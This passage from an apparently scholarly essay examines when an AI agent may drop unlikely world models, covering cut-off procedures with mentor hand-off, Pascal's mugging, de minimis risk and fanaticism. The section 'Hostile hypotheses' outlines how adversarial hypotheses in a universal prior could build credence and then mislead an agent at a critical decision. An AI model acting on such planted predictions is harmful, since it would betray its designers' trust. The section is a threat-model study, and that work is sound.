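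An agent should also compare decisions instead of total risk estimates. The cut-off was good enough if the light load remains the best choice even when the estimated risk doubles, but it may not have been if the best choice changes, even when the risk rises by only 2%.

A planner tends to favour actions whose risks are missing from its models. A power plant has no similar tendency towards the failures its analysts forgot, so a given omission is likely to be more dangerous in an agent than in a plant.

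### A procedure

These points lead to the following procedure for an agent that has a mentor:

1. State the tolerable risk. The designers decide how much expected loss they will accept from pruning in a year, and divide it by the number of decisions.
2. Bound the loss. They find L, the most that one available action could lose compared with another under any model.
3. Derive the cut-off by dividing the tolerable loss per decision by L. The result is the largest ε the agent may use.
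4. Choose an action using the models that remain.
5. Lower ε tenfold and choose again.
6. Act if the choice is the same. If it changes, hand the decision to the mentor.

The first step is a value judgement, which regulators make openly. The NRC, for instance, calls an increase in core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ a year small if the plant's total is below about 10⁻⁴ a year. The third step relies on a ceiling on the loss. The formal agents' cut-offs β and α depend instead on the prior of one particular model, and η depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

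If the designers knew ε and L exactly, the third step would be enough, because the regret could not exceed the tolerance. They usually don't, so the fifth step is included as well. It will sometimes raise a false alarm when two actions are almost equally good and a tiny change in the weights reverses their order. The agent can avoid most false alarms by asking for help only if its first choice now looks worse than the new one by more than the tolerance.

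Suppose the robot makes 1,000 crossings a year and its designers accept an expected loss of 10 a year, or 0.01 per crossing. With an L of 10,000, ε has to be one in a million. If each model has half the weight of the one before, the robot needs 20 models to choose and 24 to check its choice. If the weights fall as 1/k², it needs about 608,000 to choose and about 6 million to check.

A robot that can consult only 100,000 models per crossing can't follow the procedure in the second case. It could leave every heavy load to the mentor, or its designers could reduce the worst possible loss. If a float and a tow rope cut that loss to 100, the permitted ε rises to one in ten thousand. The robot then needs about 6,100 models to choose and 61,000 to check, a total within its limit.

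## Is it ever right to ignore a small probability?

Most of the agents described so far drop world models because consulting them all takes too much computation. Some philosophers argue that even an agent with unlimited computing power should ignore sufficiently remote possibilities, mainly because an agent that weighs every possibility by its payoff can be persuaded to do almost anything.

### Pascal's mugging

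In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger can and will deliver. The expected gain is therefore 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

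Pascal could reply that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes it. If his credence in a promise of *n* days falls faster than 1/*n*, bigger promises don't help the mugger. But a prior that halves with every bit of description doesn't fall that fast. The phrase "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100" has about forty characters. At eight bits each, they lower the prior by a factor of about 10⁹⁶, far less than the number the phrase describes.

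Pascal could also reply that some other stranger might reward people who keep their wallets. But the two possibilities cancel only if they are equally likely, and the mugger's promise is at least weak evidence that he will reward Pascal for handing over his.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it prefers any chance of a large enough payoff, however tiny, to any certain good, however great. Expected value maximisation is fanatical if value has no upper limit. People often defend it by saying that gains and losses average out in the long run, but Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a case where they don't. Every fifty years, Satan offers to flip a coin that is heavily biased towards tails. Tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, and heads creates an enormous number of happy planets. The chance of heads ever coming up in 20 million flips is practically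 zero, but the prize is large enough to make up for it. Humanity maximises expected value by accepting every time, and almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

The argument from the mugging can be set out in four steps:

1. If value has no upper limit and every probability counts in proportion to its size, some finite promise makes it rational to hand over the wallet.
2. Handing over the wallet is never rational, whatever the mugger promises.
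3. Value has no upper limit.
4. Therefore, some probabilities are too small to count in proportion to their size.

A critic can reject the first premise by arguing that credence in a promise should fall faster than the promised reward grows, or the second by accepting fanaticism. The third premise is false for many artificial agents. Cohen and Hutter scale all future reward to lie between 0 and 1, so a promise with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ can't change a plan's average value by more than 10⁻¹⁶. The mugging therefore gives the designers of such an agent little reason to ignore small probabilities. The conclusion also doesn't require ignoring them, because an agent could give them some weight, but less than in proportion to their size.

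### Treating small probabilities as zero

The simplest rule is to choose a limit, treat every outcome with a lower probability as impossible, and maximise expected value over the rest. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 in response to what is now called the St Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands on heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on flip *n*. Each possible *n* adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ, or one dollar, so the expected value is infinite. With a limit of one in a million, only the first 19 flips count, and the game is worth about $19.

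In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Nicholas Smith (2014) argued that it is permissible to ignore probabilities below some limit. Bradley Monton went further in 2019, arguing that people ought to ignore them. Kosonen points out that when a choice has finitely many outcomes, Smith's limit can be lower than any relevant probability, so his rule might not exclude anything. Smith's view therefore gives an agent little support for dropping any world model from a finite list.

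In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) object to any rule that treats a risk as *de minimis*, or small enough to ignore, because its probability is below some limit. They describe a choice between two playground paints that differ only in that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance of such a child visiting is below the limit, the rule rates the paints as equally good, although one is plainly safer.

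Using the ignored probabilities to break ties doesn't help when the options are not quite tied, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) note in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. If the safer paint cost one cent more, the agent would choose the dangerous one. Breaking ties this way also requires the agent to keep the models it was supposed to drop.

### How finely to divide the possibilities

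Whether an outcome falls below the limit depends on how the agent describes it, as with the hundred variants of the cracked bridge. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any limit. An agent that lists them separately would ignore the whole offer. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. The game is clearly worth playing, even though each result is very unlikely.

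Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end whose combined probability is below the limit, except to break ties. With a limit of 5%, a 10% chance of a collapse now counts, even if it is split among many models. But a 4% chance of a collapse falls within the worst tail, so the robot ignores it.

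In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) tries to solve the problem by ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, instead of improbable ones. Suppose we ignore probabilities below 1 in 15,000, and a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos. We would ignore each risk separately, but not the 1 in 10,000 chance that the house contains either type. Abnormality doesn't add up in this way, so splitting the risk by type doesn't change whether we ignore it. However, the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal. A bridge collapse would need a special explanation, so Smith's rule could exclude the models that a safe agent needs.

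Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the problem extends to how an agent divides up its decisions. Suppose a regulator ignores any chemical with less than a 1% chance of killing someone in a given town. A chemical that gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death passes this test in a town of 1,000 people. If 5,000 such towns use it, the chance that somebody dies is over 99%. Their argument runs as follows:

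1. A limit applies either to each decision separately or to all decisions together.
2. If it applies separately, agents may ignore risks that together make a death almost certain.
3. Nobody should ignore an almost certain death.
4. If it applies to all decisions together, an agent has to add up every risk, including those from decisions not yet made, which no limited agent can do.
5. Therefore, the rule is either wrong or unusable.

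The fourth premise is the weakest. An agent that prunes doesn't have to predict every future risk, because its designers can divide a yearly limit on expected loss among its decisions, as in the procedure described earlier. This limits the combined loss if the designers know how many decisions and agents there will be. If a designer accepts an expected loss of 10 a year from one robot and then sells a million of them, the total is 10 million a year.

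Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, discuss a possible fix, which is to ignore a risk only when strong evidence supports its low probability. Their earlier paper already contained an answer to this, since the same dilemma arises at any level of evidence for which someone sets a limit.

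### Paying for nothing

Kosonen shows that a trader can exploit agents that ignore small probabilities. Suppose an agent ignores any probability below 1% and holds a ticket with a 1.5% chance of a prize worth 100. If the ticket wins, the trader will offer to swap the prize for a coin toss that pays 300 on heads and nothing on tails. The agent knows it will accept, because the toss is worth 150 on average. It therefore treats its ticket as a 0.75% chance of 300, which is below the 1% limit, and values it at zero.

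The trader now offers the agent a ticket with the same 1.5% chance of 100 but no later swap, for a fee of 1. The agent values this at 0.5 after the fee, so it pays. It could have had the same chance for free by keeping its ticket and refusing the swap.

To avoid the fee, the agent could commit in advance to refusing the swap. Kosonen argues that such commitments cause problems in other cases, and a version with the delivery robot shows why. Suppose a route has a 5% chance of leading to a damaged bridge, where crossing saves a minute but carries a 10% risk of collapse. A robot that arrived there without a plan would turn back. At the depot, however, the risk of a collapse is only 0.5%, which is below the robot's 1% limit, so the robot ignores it and plans to cross. If it keeps to that plan when it reaches a damaged bridge, it takes a risk ten times its limit to save a minute.

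These cases count against the rule, but they don't show that its main rival is better. Kosonen acknowledges that an agent that maximises expected value with no upper limit on value will also accept gambles that are arbitrarily close to a certain loss. The mugging is an example.

### Timid or reckless

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of tiny probabilities has an unattractive consequence. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and dies that night.

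There are three ways to respond. On a *reckless* theory, every trade is worth taking, which is essentially fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, at least one trade is not worth taking, even though it offers an arbitrarily large gain for a tiny increase in risk. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Ignoring small probabilities is a timid view, and it looks especially bad when the outcomes are harms. An agent that ignores probabilities below 1% would rather run a 0.9% risk of destroying a city than a 1.1% risk of breaking a vase. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, likewise objects that such an agent disregards how bad an excluded outcome is.

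An upper limit on value is also timid, but it has a different drawback. If the universe already contains enough good to be near the limit, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty adds almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that the value of helping them could depend on how well things went in distant galaxies long ago.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless option. His paper *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) and his earlier forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* argue that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. One consequence of rejecting it is that tiny differences in probability become absurdly important, as in the example of the city and the vase. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* takes the opposite side and treats fanaticism as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. Another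 drawback of recklessness, according to Beckstead and Thomas, is that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite certainty.

Both sides' theories have serious problems, but of the two kinds of timidity, ignoring small probabilities is riskier for a designer than capping value. An agent with a cap on value can still compare a small risk of a disaster with a small risk of a nuisance, at least when the stakes are well below the cap, whereas an agent that ignores small probabilities disregards both risks.

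### Where the tail ends

A small probability can also decide an ordinary policy calculation. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in a 2009 paper with his "dismal theorem", which concerns fat-tailed distributions, where the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size. Weitzman argued that people with limited data face a fat tail even if each individual model has a thin one, because they don't know how widely outcomes vary and have to average over the possibilities.

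He combined this with a standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Society should then give up an infinite amount today to secure one more unit in the future, unless the analyst limits how bad things can get. With such a limit, the amount is finite but depends heavily on the limit.

In a simpler example, a disaster of size *x* causes a loss of *x*⁴, and sizes start at 1. In the fat-tailed case, the chance of a disaster larger than *x* is 1/*x*³. In the thin-tailed case, it is e^(1−*x*), which falls much faster when *x* is large. The table shows the expected loss if an agent ignores the largest disasters.

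| Discarded probability | Expected loss, fat tail | Expected loss, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 27 | 58 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 297 | 65 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2,997 | 65 |

Discarding a millionth of the probability hardly changes the expected loss with the thin tail. With the fat tail, the expected loss grows about tenfold each time the agent includes disasters a thousand times less likely, so it doesn't stabilize at any cut-off in the table.

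William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Costello, Neubert, Polasky and Solow responded in 2010 that warming can't be unlimited, and that society should pay only a finite amount if the distribution of temperatures has an upper bound.

Limiting the size of a disaster makes the expected loss finite, but the result may still depend heavily on the limit chosen. In the fat-tailed example, a maximum size of 50 gives an expected loss of about 147, and a maximum of 100 gives about 297. A ceiling on the loss itself works better. If no disaster can cause a loss greater than 10,000, the expected loss is at most 27 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 37, however far the tail extends. Designers who can justify such a ceiling don't have to decide how large a disaster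 could be.

### One model's veto

Keeping remote possibilities can also do practical harm, above all in a worst-case agent. A model with a credence of 0.001 has little effect on an average, but it can make a worst-case agent reject a plan as effectively as a model with a credence of 0.9. False alarms therefore add up, as they do in a large ensemble. If an agent retains 608 models and each independently flags 1% of harmless actions, the agent gets at least one false alarm for 99.8% of them.

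Refusing to act isn't always safe. When a robot is carrying medicine, one model may predict that someone will die if it crosses the bridge, and another that someone will die if it waits. Every plan then has the same worst case, so the robot has no basis for choosing, even if the first model is a thousand times more likely than the second. The over-cautious guardrail in the slot-machine experiment had a milder form of this problem.

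Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme pessimism, in which an agent plans for the worst possible return, can hurt performance, according to Cohen and Hutter's review of earlier work. He proposed a compromise in which the agent assumes that, at each future step, it will take the worst available action with some fixed probability and the best one otherwise.

Suppose a path runs beside a river for ten steps, and the worst action at each step is to fall in. A fully pessimistic agent treats a fall as certain and never uses the path. An agent that assumes a 1% chance of the worst action at each step estimates the total risk at about 10%, so it will use the path if that saves enough time. Gaskett's agents planned for bad events and bad actions, not for uncertainty about which world model was true, so his finding is only indirect evidence about pruning. It does show that planning for the worst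 can make an agent perform worse even in simple tasks.

### Hostile hypotheses

Some remote models may be worse than useless. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a very broad prior could contain hypotheses shaped by adversaries. The universal prior covers every computer program that could produce the agent's observations, and favours short programs. His argument has roughly these steps:

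1. A short program can specify the laws of a simple universe in which intelligent life eventually develops.
2. The inhabitants may work out that agents elsewhere use the universal prior, and may want to influence them.
3. They can write predictions of such an agent's observations in some easily described place in their universe. A program that simulates the universe and reads out that place is then one of the agent's hypotheses.
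4. The predictions can be accurate for years, which earns the hypothesis credence, and then turn false when an important decision depends on them.

An agent may give substantial credence to a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants predict the agent's observations, if that program is about as short as a direct description of the world. Critics can doubt that the inhabitants could identify the agent and predict its observations with no direct access to its world. They can also argue that a limit on running time excludes the hypothesis, since simulating a whole universe takes far more computation than any real agent has. No real agent searches through all programs, so the argument is mainly a warning about idealised designs.

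If hostile hypotheses have low credence, pruning protects the agent against them. A hypothesis with a credence of 10⁻⁶ that predicts a loss of 10⁹ from some action lowers that action's average value by 1,000, which is a form of Pascal's mugging that arises within the agent's own prior. But a cut-off based on credence can't separate a hostile hypothesis that has predicted everything correctly from a true catastrophe model, because both fit the data and both predict disaster after an action the agent hasn't tried. If Christiano is right that hostile hypotheses could have high credence, pruning wouldn't remove them.

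The imitator described earlier has a better defence because it gives each action the lowest probability that any retained model assigns. A hostile model can therefore make it ask the mentor more often, but can't make it take an action that the other models rule out.

### Principle or economy

People often confuse two questions about small probabilities. One is whether a small probability should count at all, which arises even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The other is whether an agent with too little computing power may leave it out of its calculations. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* takes a third position, defending ignoring tiny probabilities on the basis of what people can know, not how they should value gambles.

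Suppose one agent ignores every probability below 10⁻⁶ on principle. Another weighs every possibility in proportion to its probability, but consulting a model uses computation worth 0.01 per decision, so it drops any model when the expected loss from doing so is less than 0.01.

| Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Ignoring on principle | Saving computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁴ | 0.001 | Drop | Drop |
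| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁹ | 100 | Drop | Keep |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.001 | Keep | Drop |

The two agents disagree in both directions. In the last row, the second agent drops a model whose probability is ten times the first agent's limit, but it keeps the model that matters most. (It would also need a limit on the total expected loss it drops, as in the earlier test for dropping models.)

Arguments about fanaticism therefore don't settle how an ordinary agent should prune. Someone can think that every probability counts and still drop most models. Rejecting Pascal's mugger is also compatible with objecting to dropping a one-in-a-thousand risk of a collapse. But justifying pruning by the computation it saves requires at least a rough upper limit on the loss under each dropped model. A designer who prunes by credence without such a limit is ignoring small probabilities regardless of the stakes, and needs the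 philosophers' argument for doing so.
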